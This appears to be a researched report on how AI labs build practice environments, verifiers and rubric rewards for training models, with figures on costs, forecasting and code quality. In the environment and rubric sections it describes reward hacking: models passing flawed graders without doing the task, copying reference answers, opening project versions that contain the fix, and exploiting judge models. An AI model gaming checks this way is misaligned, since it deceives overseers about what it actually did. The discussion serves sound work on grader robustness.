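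Rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be and teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues reward learning progress instead. For a program with output *y*, the reward is

*r* = | ∇*L*(*y*) · *P*(θ<sub>past</sub> − θ<sub>now</sub>) |

Here ∇*L*(*y*) describes how the learner's weights would have to change to predict *y* better, and θ<sub>past</sub> − θ<sub>now</sub> describes how they have moved since the halfway point of training so far. *P* adjusts for the different step sizes that training uses for different weights. If the learner already predicts a sequence well, its weights would need almost no change, and the reward is near zero. If the sequence is noise, the change needed has little to do with what the learner has been learning, so the reward is again small. The reward is high for sequences that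 would move the weights further in the direction they have recently been moving.

The generator soon found programs that print recognisable mathematical sequences. By round 512, it had found some that print sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous two, like the Fibonacci numbers. A search of 164 million random programs in the same language found no such programs.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on web text, computer code, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily with computing power *C*, following the curve

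*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*<sup>−α</sup>

where *L* is the prediction error and *E* is the level below which it won't fall. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computing power removes about a quarter of the error above *E*. Published values of α for models trained directly on text are between about 0.05 and 0.10. The learner could also pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples placed in front of it.

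This method may not overtake ordinary pretraining despite its steeper curve, because the floor *E* is higher for a learner that never sees any facts about the world. Its predictions are still poor. A version with 1 million parameters needed 5.34 bits per byte on web text, compared with 8 for treating all 256 possible bytes as equally likely and less than 1 for large models trained on text. The biggest model in the study had under 25 million parameters. Practice on human-designed artificial grammars gave better results than this method on text and code, but worse results on images and sound.

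Natural data also had some influence. Cowsik and colleagues used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They acknowledge this as a limited leak, since natural data never changed the weights directly. They also chose the reward formula after trying several at small scale. Without any natural data, they would have found it much harder to tell which formula was working.

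The method may be more useful as a preliminary stage. A model that started from self-play needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish training, compared with 588 million for one that started from random weights. For audio, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. The final difference in performance was small, and the token counts exclude the self-play stage.

Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from facts that happen to be true of a particular world. Self-play can supply the patterns, but they think the facts have to come from contact with the world.

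### Have later methods removed the plateau?

Several newer systems try to keep the problems varied or to extend self-play to longer tasks. The most encouraging result comes from *MM-Zero* (2026), in which a model that handles both images and text generates its own pictures and questions. Its average score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five, with no sign of levelling off. But five rounds may be too few to reveal a plateau, since Bailey and colleagues saw the worst degeneration only after millions of attempts.

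*Beyond Uncertainty* modifies R-Zero by adding a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This could expose some mistakes that a single solver would repeat with confidence, but not mistakes that all the versions share. That limitation is serious if the versions come from the same model.

Other methods bring in material from outside the loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the challenger a few human-written examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human-written and model-written problems of medium difficulty. This should make the challenger less likely to drift into a narrow range of questions, but it requires some human data.

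Software repair is this section's best test of self-play on long tasks, since the model has to explore a project, edit several files and run tests before it gets a result. Wei and colleagues trained for only 150 steps, so it is unclear how long their gains would have continued. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds stronger models as teachers. It keeps a planted bug only if the original project runs, the change is valid, and the chosen tests go from passing to failing while the others still pass. The student then learns from its own attempts and the teachers' demonstrations, on bugs that it sometimes fixes and at least one teacher fixes more often. This helps the student where it needs it but, like distillation, is less useful to the lab with the best model.

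None of this work shows a language model improving indefinitely on problems it invents itself. The methods that keep producing gains for longer usually draw on outside material, such as real software, a list of unsolved problems, human examples or a stronger model. A lab can get all of these without releasing anything, so although the plateaus give reason to doubt that self-play can do without outside material, they don't suggest that the material must come from users.

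## How are practice environments built, and what do they cost?

A model could practise on planted bugs because programmers had already written the software and its tests. Most other work has no ready-made environment, so someone has to build one, write tasks for it and decide how to score them. A lab can do all this before it releases a model, but so far doing so has taken a lot of human labour.

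### One spreadsheet task

In early 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews for Epoch AI with 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. One of their examples is a clone of Excel in which the model has to make a pivot table, which groups rows of data and totals them. With some invented details, the task has four parts:

1. The starting state is a workbook listing 5,000 sales, each with a region and an amount. The environment restores the same workbook for every rollout.
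2. The permitted actions are clicks and keystrokes. After each one, the model receives a new picture or text description of the screen.
3. The prompt asks for a pivot table of revenue by region.
4. The grader, which is the verifier here, is a program that compares the saved workbook with a reference solution.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of an environment, which has states *s*, actions *a*, a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that an action leads to each possible next state, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and a rule for what the model observes. In the Excel clone, the state includes all 5,000 sales, but the observation may include only the 40 on screen, so a model can fail just because it never scrolled down.

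A flawed grader can pass a model that hasn't done the task. Suppose the task is to make a pivot table of sales by region, and the grader only checks that the correct total for each region appears in the right cell. A model could select each region's sales, read the sum at the bottom of the window and type it in. It would pass without making a pivot table, and its totals would be wrong as soon as someone corrected a sale. The designer could have the grader change one sale, refresh the table and check that the total changes too. Even then, the model could copy the reference workbook if it's in a folder the model can open.

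Training reinforces whatever passes, so a trick that turns up in one rollout in a hundred can become the model's usual method. A grader can also reject a correct solution, perhaps because it lists the regions in a different order from the reference answer, and training then discourages that solution.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, even though models had been reward hacking less over the previous year. In software tasks, for example, models have searched for the solution or opened later versions of the project that contain the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Plato, a startup that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, also checks how the model reached its result and whether it followed the rules, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*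 (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What a task costs

An Excel clone can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost of building it. A coding environment often has just one, because it is fairly cheap to set up a software project at a particular point in its history. Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Clone of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed clone of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
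| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The website figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such clones. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel.)

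In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, ignoring the cost of the environments themselves. Training on the tasks would cost more than buying them. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. At that rate, training would cost $1.2 billion for 500,000 tasks and $12 billion for 5 million. A bad $200 task can therefore waste computing power worth 12 times its price.

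Buyers also want tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. With a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts is

1 − 0.98<sup>64</sup> ≈ 73%

and in 128 rollouts it is 92%. So more than a quarter of sound tasks at that level would look impossible after 64 rollouts. A builder can check by asking a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer. Some buyers want a few tasks that the model can't yet do, because these may become learnable later in training. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, a lab might drop the task for a harder one.

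The kinds of tasks in demand have been changing. Mathematics tasks are easy to make, but one founder said that skill at them doesn't carry over well to other work. Coding tasks increasingly include the tools used alongside code, such as software for assigning work to team members. Office tasks often need a copy of a commercial product, and one lab researcher complained that many sellers use AI to produce buggy copies that are useless for training.

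The interviewees found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality. One founder said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Buyers also worry that contractors will use chatbots to do the work, because they would then be paying for human expertise and getting text that a model could already write. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for this.

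### Spending since the interviews

No lab publishes its total spending on environments. According to the publication Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on all outside data, compared with tens of billions on computing power. The data company Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). These payments cover all the training data the contractors produce, not just environments.

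Smaller companies specialise. Halluminate, which has nine employees, builds environments for financial work and says that four of the five leading American developers of closed models are paying customers. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) puts the company's annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training, which would make them 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. If the labour needed grew in proportion, a $2,000 task would then cost $16,000 to $32,000, so even a company that relies on experts has a strong reason to automate.

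These companies may not last, despite their high revenue today. The Information argues that they have no obvious long-term advantage over competitors. Labs are also building more environments themselves, which keeps their priorities secret and avoids paying a supplier's profit margin. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers partly so that competition will lower prices.

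### Letting programs build the environments

Automation has gone furthest in coding. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a collection of software tasks, started as 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 public projects. A program kept changes that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. Finally, the program ran the tests before and after the human fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed at first, the fix made all the failing tests pass, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, or about one for every 21 pull requests.

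Kourabi and Patel expect that leading labs use similar methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2025 model V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. At the prices above, they would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Running the tasks also takes a lot of engineering. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 copies of its environments at once.

Since then, developers have used models to do more of the building. Li and colleagues list Nemotron-Terminal, which used DeepSeek-V3.2 to create coding environments, and SWE-Universe, which used a Qwen model to turn GitHub projects into tasks. The coding model KAT-Coder-V2 was trained in environments built with help from Claude. As with distillation, this kind of help benefits the leading lab least.

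Some systems build environments without starting from an existing project or website. AutoForge first has a model design the data and the tools. In an online shop, the tools might find a customer, look up an order and issue a refund. AutoForge maps which tools depend on others, then follows a random path through the map to get a sequence of steps. Running that sequence produces the correct final state of the shop's database before any model has tried the task, and a grader can later compare it with the state that a model leaves behind. AgentSynth also creates tasks that are easier to make than to solve, by joining subtasks that are easy one at a time into a long task that is hard to do in one go.

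Other researchers replace the software with a language model that predicts what would appear on the screen after each action. This is flexible, but the model can invent results or contradict itself during a long session.

Li and colleagues found well-established methods for checking that automatically built environments are correct. A program can confirm that an environment runs and that a known solution passes, and some researchers also test the grader against human judgements. Work on diversity, difficulty and fidelity is still preliminary.

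Researchers often measure a task's difficulty by counting its steps or tools, but a long task can still be easy, so it is better to measure how often strong models or people succeed. To make tasks more diverse, they remove those whose descriptions are too similar. This reduces repetition but doesn't show whether a whole kind of work is missing. Fidelity is how closely the environment resembles what it copies. A simulated shop might process every refund without an error but omit the manager's approval that a real shop requires. A model could then pass every test and learn to issue refunds without approval.

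### Buying experience without deploying a model

Labs can also buy evidence of how people do real work. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that more than 100 former bankers worked on OpenAI's Project Mercury for $150 an hour. According to The Decoder, each participant built one financial model a week for a transaction such as a merger, then refined it after feedback. The reviewers' comments also went into the training data. At $150 an hour, the price of a $200 task would cover 80 minutes of a banker's time, and the price of a $2,000 task would cover about 13 hours.

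A lab can train a model to imitate such examples directly. Barber and Denain note that this makes sense when experts can easily produce good work but nobody can build a reliable grader. Imitation needs only one good example of a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ in quality.

OpenAI has also asked contractors for work from their past and current jobs. *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* (Outlook Business, citing Wired) reports that the company requested actual documents and spreadsheets, each with the manager's original instruction. OpenAI supplied a tool for removing confidential material. Outlook Business says the files were for training and evaluation, while *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) mentions only testing. If OpenAI trains on them, the instruction could serve as the prompt and the finished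 file as the reference solution. The steps in between are missing, but a model could search for its own through reinforcement learning.

Recordings of people at work, like those Meta tried to collect from its staff, show the steps of their work. Transformer reports that the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. A screen recording shows an analyst deleting a column but not why.

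Some companies now sell a fuller record. OOAK, a startup in Paris, licenses emails, chats and project files from about 70 organisations and turns them into environments. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) reports that it typically pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal. Its software replaces each person's name with one substitute used throughout the records, so that someone can still follow a decision from an email to a project file. The records can also link actions to their outcomes, such as an order to evidence that the goods reached the warehouse. OOAK says its annualised revenue has passed $100 million, a figure it calculated from only two months of sales.

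Constantin (2026) reports in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* that micro1, a competitor, plans to spend $1 billion on company data within 12 months and pays more than $1 million for the most unusual collections. Neither company's figures measure how much the data improves a model.

Failed companies sell their records too. Google offered $10 million for the files of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, and micro1 then bid $12.5 million. Such data has no reliable market price, according to Shao (2026), in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*. In November 2026, a judge approved the sale to Google, which intends to train AI on the data. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the data includes an estimated 100 million emails. After the flight attendants' union objected, Google agreed to exclude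 employees' medical and disciplinary records and to have an independent assessor check that the remaining data no longer identified people.

Company records could fill some of the gaps that synthetic text leaves, because they show how particular firms work. But they show only the results of decisions people made. If a model in training offers a supplier a different price from the one in the records, the environment has to simulate the supplier's reply. Deployment would produce a real reply, but only one for each offer.

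Deployment also helps labs build some environments. Barber and Denain note that Cursor can make training tasks from its users' data, and one researcher they interviewed said that good tasks require knowing how people use the tools. A lab with many users therefore has an advantage in building environments, even if the model it trains in them has never been deployed.

### Who will build the next ones?

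*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) argues that environments built by experts are the bottleneck in AI progress. It points out that AlphaGo Zero used more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but could only play Go because it had trained only on Go. According to the paper, teaching a model an infrastructure engineer's whole job requires environments that test whether the systems it builds stay secure, survive faults and cope with growth. Simple tests of whether the code works miss most of this. The paper calls for specialists to spend months designing such environments full time, since much of what they know isn't written down.

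Besiroglu and colleagues wrote this essay for Mechanize, which sells environments, and it ends with a recruitment pitch. Peter McIntyre, who runs another environment company, Trajectory Labs, similarly told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint. For example, building tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions requires skilled attackers, and there are few of them. McIntyre also has a commercial interest in this view, but labs are willing to pay for expert work, which gives it some independent support.

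Others argue that this is temporary. Once AI can do AI research, they say, it could generate its own environments within months and develop a learning algorithm that needs far less data. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects potential profits to be enough of an incentive to overcome shortages in the meantime. Sceptics reply that a model can't simulate messy real work it has never seen.

Halluminate's tests partly support the sceptics. In August 2026, it gave seven leading models 88 tasks, written and reviewed by professionals and based on anonymised private-equity deals. The best model averaged 51%. Models missed required changes and relied on information that later emails had replaced. They would probably have trouble designing a grader to catch mistakes they miss themselves, although a model can sometimes check work it couldn't have produced.

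The answer may depend on whether a model has anything to compare its environment with. A model that writes an Excel clone can run the same actions in real Excel and fix any differences without an expert's help. No such program exists for a merger negotiation, so a model that simulates one needs experts or records to determine whether a real buyer would have accepted the offer.

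## Which domains lack cheap verifiers?

Most work is harder to check than a clone of Excel but easier to check than a merger negotiation. People can usually tell good work from bad eventually, but training requires thousands of these judgements quickly.

### Solving and checking

A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, yet anyone can quickly see whether it works. Some tasks have almost no asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

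According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem that has an agreed right answer and a fast, reliable check that can run on many attempts at once.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. When labs buy environments, much of what they pay for is this preparation.

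### Starting again from the same place

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models had improved much more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to tell whether an online order went through. His main answer was that such tasks are verifiable but often not replayable. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already combined these two conditions in *Verifiability*, where he argued that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each.

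These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any kind of work:

1. Can someone state what counts as success, clearly enough for experts to agree?
2. Can a program decide whether an attempt succeeded?
3. Does the result come soon, within minutes or hours?
4. Is the check cheap enough to repeat thousands of times?
5. Can many copies of the model start from the same situation?

The third and fifth questions matter more than they may seem to. Suppose a model needs 100 rounds of learning, with 64 attempts of ten minutes each in every round. If 64 copies run in parallel, training takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. If they have to take turns, it takes 44 days. If each round has to wait a year for a business to succeed or fail, training takes a century, however many copies there are. Even 100 rounds is a low number, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps.

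The ratings below are rough, and each row covers a wide range of tasks.

| Work | Success stated | Automatic check | Soon | Cheap | Replayable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that passes tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintainable software | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Computer use | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Only in clones |
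| Forecasting | Yes | Yes | Past events only | Yes | Past events only |
| Medical advice | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | No | No |
| Law | Partly | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Research judgement | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Running a company | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Politics | Elections only | Elections only | No | No | No |

### Code that passes and code that lasts

Formal proof meets all five conditions once someone has written the statement in a language such as Lean. Software with tests nearly meets them, but the tests can be wrong. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject other working solutions.

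Tests also don't check everything programmers care about. The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written what. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems, and 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those 265, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

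The maintainers were also imperfect verifiers. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes METR showed them, all of which the projects had previously accepted, so experts only partly agree on what counts as success. METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do, since the models had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Speed is the hardest condition to meet when verifying that software is maintainable, because the problems with bad code appear when somebody tries to change it later. Shaswat Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a way to test for these problems sooner in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They took 1,377 software problems and removed the bodies of the functions that the solution would have to change. An AI agent rewrote the missing code, and they kept its version only if it restored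 the original behaviour. The agent then tried to solve the original problem twice, once starting from its own code and once from the human code.

In 12 of 16 comparisons across four models and four benchmarks, the agent solved fewer problems when it built on its own code. In the worst case its success rate fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. Small differences in how the code handled errors and unexpected inputs predicted the drop better than the usual measures of code complexity, which didn't explain it.

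Agents seem to do worse on longer sequences of changes. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend their own programs through a series of new requirements, and no agent got through every stage of any problem. Their code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written projects.

A lab could turn the two-step experiment into a verifier by rewarding code according to how often another agent manages to extend it. With eight follow-up attempts for each piece of code, checking might take eight times as much compute as writing. The reward would also favour code that agents can easily change once, which may not be easy for people to maintain over ten years.

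### Computer use

Ordering a product or filing a form fails only the last condition, and only on live websites. Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once models could build faithful clones of common applications. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes coding agents that copy real websites and then check each practice task against the copy's database. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), the task is to build the copy. An agent explores a running application, writes its own version, and keeps revising it to match the original's behaviour.

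Scores have since become high. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, August 2026) reported that an agent called Sai completed 73% of the tasks in a test of multi-step computer work, compared with about 63% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits Patel's prediction but doesn't confirm the explanation, because nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from clones. Developers may also have reduced other obstacles Patel mentioned, such as the shortage of visual material in pretraining.

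Checking only the final result can overstate these agents' abilities. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and had model judges check each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld test, which checks only the end state.

### Forecasting: replaying the past

A forecast can be checked only once the outcome is known. If a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June, the lab may have to wait until June to score it. A lab can't wait months between rounds of training, but it can use past events whose outcomes the model doesn't know. It picks a past date, gives the model only the news available by then, asks for a probability, and scores it immediately. It can repeat this from the same date as often as it likes.

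The usual reward for a yes-or-no question comes from the Brier score:

*r* = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the model's probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecast of 70% loses 0.21 on average, a forecast of 50% loses 0.25, and a forecast of 100% loses 0.30. The honest probability does best over many questions, although luck affects the result of each one.

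*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first language models trained this way. The 14-billion-parameter model read news headlines alongside each question and matched or beat the accuracy of o1, then one of OpenAI's best models.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to do its own research. They made 3,965 tasks from 1,028 events on Polymarket, a website where people bet on the news, by replaying most of the events from several dates. For each task, the model searched a news archive, read articles, optionally ran calculations, and gave a probability for every possible outcome.

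They guarded against leaked answers in two ways. They used only training events that happened after the model, GLM-4.5-Air, came out in July 2025, so its weights could not contain the outcomes. They also limited the archive to articles dated on or before the day of the forecast.

They then tested the model on 230 events from March to May 2026. The Brier scores here are the multi-outcome version, in which lower is better.

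| | Most likely outcome correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, for comparison | 50.0% | 0.624 |

Ye and colleagues tested what the model had learned by giving the articles it found before and after training to the same set of models, including itself. The later articles improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given identical articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 higher than the untrained one. So training improved the model's search a little and its judgement of evidence much more.

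They also had to change GRPO, which normally divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. This is harmless when answers are simply right or wrong, but it distorts probabilities. Suppose again that the true chance is 70% and that the model's forecasts cluster around that figure. If the event happens, a small change in the forecast moves the reward by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 times as much. If it doesn't happen, the factor is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. That difference is what makes 70% the best forecast, and dividing by the spread removes it. Training then pushes the model towards

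(0.7 / 0.6) / (0.7 / 0.6 + 0.3 / 1.4) ≈ 0.84

and the target keeps rising as the forecasts follow it. In the experiments, the standard method did make the model overconfident, while the share of events it called correctly hardly changed. A reliable verifier is therefore not enough if the training method misuses its scores.

### Leaks, markets and long horizons

Answers can leak into training questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. More than 40% of the questions that had passed earlier checks still contained the answer. Training on the raw questions made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways. The researchers then removed leaks and weak questions, and training on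 the remaining questions, about 52,000, improved forecasting.

Live web search is even riskier, because publishers update old pages. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) blocked betting sites, removed results and sentences from after the cutoff, and had a Claude model judge whether each remaining result revealed the answer. *ForecastGym* (2026) records the evidence while a question is still open and replays it later, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the past.

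Afifi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,113 resolved questions. Its average Brier loss was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but both did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers chose ones on which the betting market was undecided, and they hid the market's price from the models. When the models could see the price, their losses fell to between 0.186 and 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the market, and no model reliably beat it.

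The results for other models are similar. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 230 events as *AlphaBet*. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market (lower is better). AI does better in some tournaments. According to Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the company's system beat most professional forecasters in a competition in autumn 2025, before Mantic had trained any model specifically to forecast. Mantic later trained an open model on about 10,000 resolved questions and raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it about level with the best general models.

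Replay can only use events that ended after the model's training text did, because the model may remember earlier outcomes. If that text ends a year ago, the lab can't safely train the model on questions that take ten years to resolve. Each new model is also trained on more recent text, which makes some old questions useless. Xu (2026) warns in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a single outcome can also reinforce bad reasoning that happened to be lucky.

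This training needs a constant supply of records of what people and governments did, but it doesn't need feedback from a model's users.

### When the model has to act

Replaying past events works for forecasting because a forecast normally doesn't change the event. A doctor, lawyer or chief executive takes actions that can change what happens, and the record includes only the results of the action taken, not those of the alternatives.

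Some medical questions can be answered quickly. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, for example, and an AI lab could train a model on past cases confirmed this way. Treatment advice is harder to check, because the benefit may take years to appear and nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Records of other patients are only a partial substitute, because doctors often give the stronger drug to sicker people, and a model trained on outcomes alone might wrongly predict that the drug does harm.

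In law, a program can check whether a cited case exists, and a lab could train a model to predict old judgments. But the record of a case doesn't show whether a different argument would have persuaded the same judge, and a new trial may take years. Even a client who wins might have been better off settling early, so winning isn't always the right measure of success.

Research judgement means choosing which questions are worth pursuing. The first condition is hard to meet here because a project that fails may still have been a good bet. Years can pass before a field knows which ideas mattered, and testing some of them takes slow laboratory work. Developers also can't assume that training on problems with known answers will be enough. The title of a 2026 paper states its finding: *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*.

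A company's profits are easy to read from its accounts, although owners may disagree about whether next year's or the next decade's matter more. The larger obstacles are that profits take time to appear and that a firm can't launch the same product a thousand times into the same market. Patel argues that without such repetition, a model can't tell which of its many decisions made the difference. Companies run quick experiments on parts of their business, such as showing two prices to different customers, but these require real customers.

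Elections have a clear winner, but they fail as verifiers for the same reasons companies do. A campaign tactic that raised a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55% would be very valuable, but by the usual statistical standards, it would take about 1,600 races with the tactic and 1,600 without it to detect the effect reliably. Reed adds that a lab could write a test of how good a model would be at becoming president, but couldn't find out whether a higher score meant anything. Governing well is even harder to check, because voters disagree about what it means, and faster or cheaper checks can't settle that disagreement.

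### How work becomes checkable

The boundary between these kinds of work can shift once people have done the slow work that makes automatic checking possible. A century ago, no machine could check a proof. People had to invent formal languages and then spend years translating ordinary mathematics into them before a model could practise on it. Clones of office software are now making office tasks checkable, dated news archives have done the same for short-range forecasts, and follow-up tasks may do so for some of what makes code maintainable.

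When a task becomes automatically checkable, the check usually covers only part of the original work. Lean can verify a proof, but mathematicians still have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving. A cloned booking site can confirm that an agent booked the cheapest flight, but not that the traveller would have accepted a 5 a.m. departure.

Delays are the hardest obstacle to remove by preparation. A lab could replace the slow outcome with a forecast, for example by rewarding a business plan as soon as a good forecaster estimates that it would succeed. But a model in training would soon learn to produce plans that the forecaster overrates, and the lab would discover the mistake only when a real business failed. Scoring work against rubrics carries a similar risk, since it also replaces the result with a model's assessment.

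## Can rubrics and model judges replace a verifier?

No program can decide whether medical advice is good, but a language model can quickly check whether an answer names the right dose or warns of a particular side effect. A list of such checks is a rubric. Training against rubrics has improved models at medical advice, scientific explanation and fiction. But if training goes on long enough, the model being trained may learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes, or to supply whatever the rubric mentions at the expense of everything else.

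### From criteria to a reward

Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace how AI developers adopted the idea, first to test models and then to train them. Training works like this:

1. An expert or a model writes criteria for a particular question, often working from a good reference answer, and gives each criterion a weight.
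2. The model in training answers the question several times.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight.

In symbols, the reward is

*r* = Σ *w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

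*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Three of the rubric's seven criteria appear below, with two invented answers. Both answers calculate the 780 mEq, but Answer A recommends giving 150 and Answer B recommends giving all 780.

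| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 10/14 = 0.71 | 5/14 = 0.36 |

GRPO then compares the rewards within the group, as it does in RLVR. Partial credit lets the model learn from a group in which no answer is perfect, but it can also reinforce dangerous answers. Answer B could harm the patient, yet training would make it more likely if the other answers in the group were even worse.

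### Do rubrics improve models?

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The small model Qwen2.5-7B then answered each question 16 times, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The most successful version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten, rather than adding up weights.

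The baseline was a model trained on marks out of ten that the judge gave without a rubric. The model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain could come from the model learning what this judge rewards. The GPQA gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because that test's questions have known answers.

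A further experiment, with training questions from HealthBench itself, shows how much the judge's information matters:

| What the judge had | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
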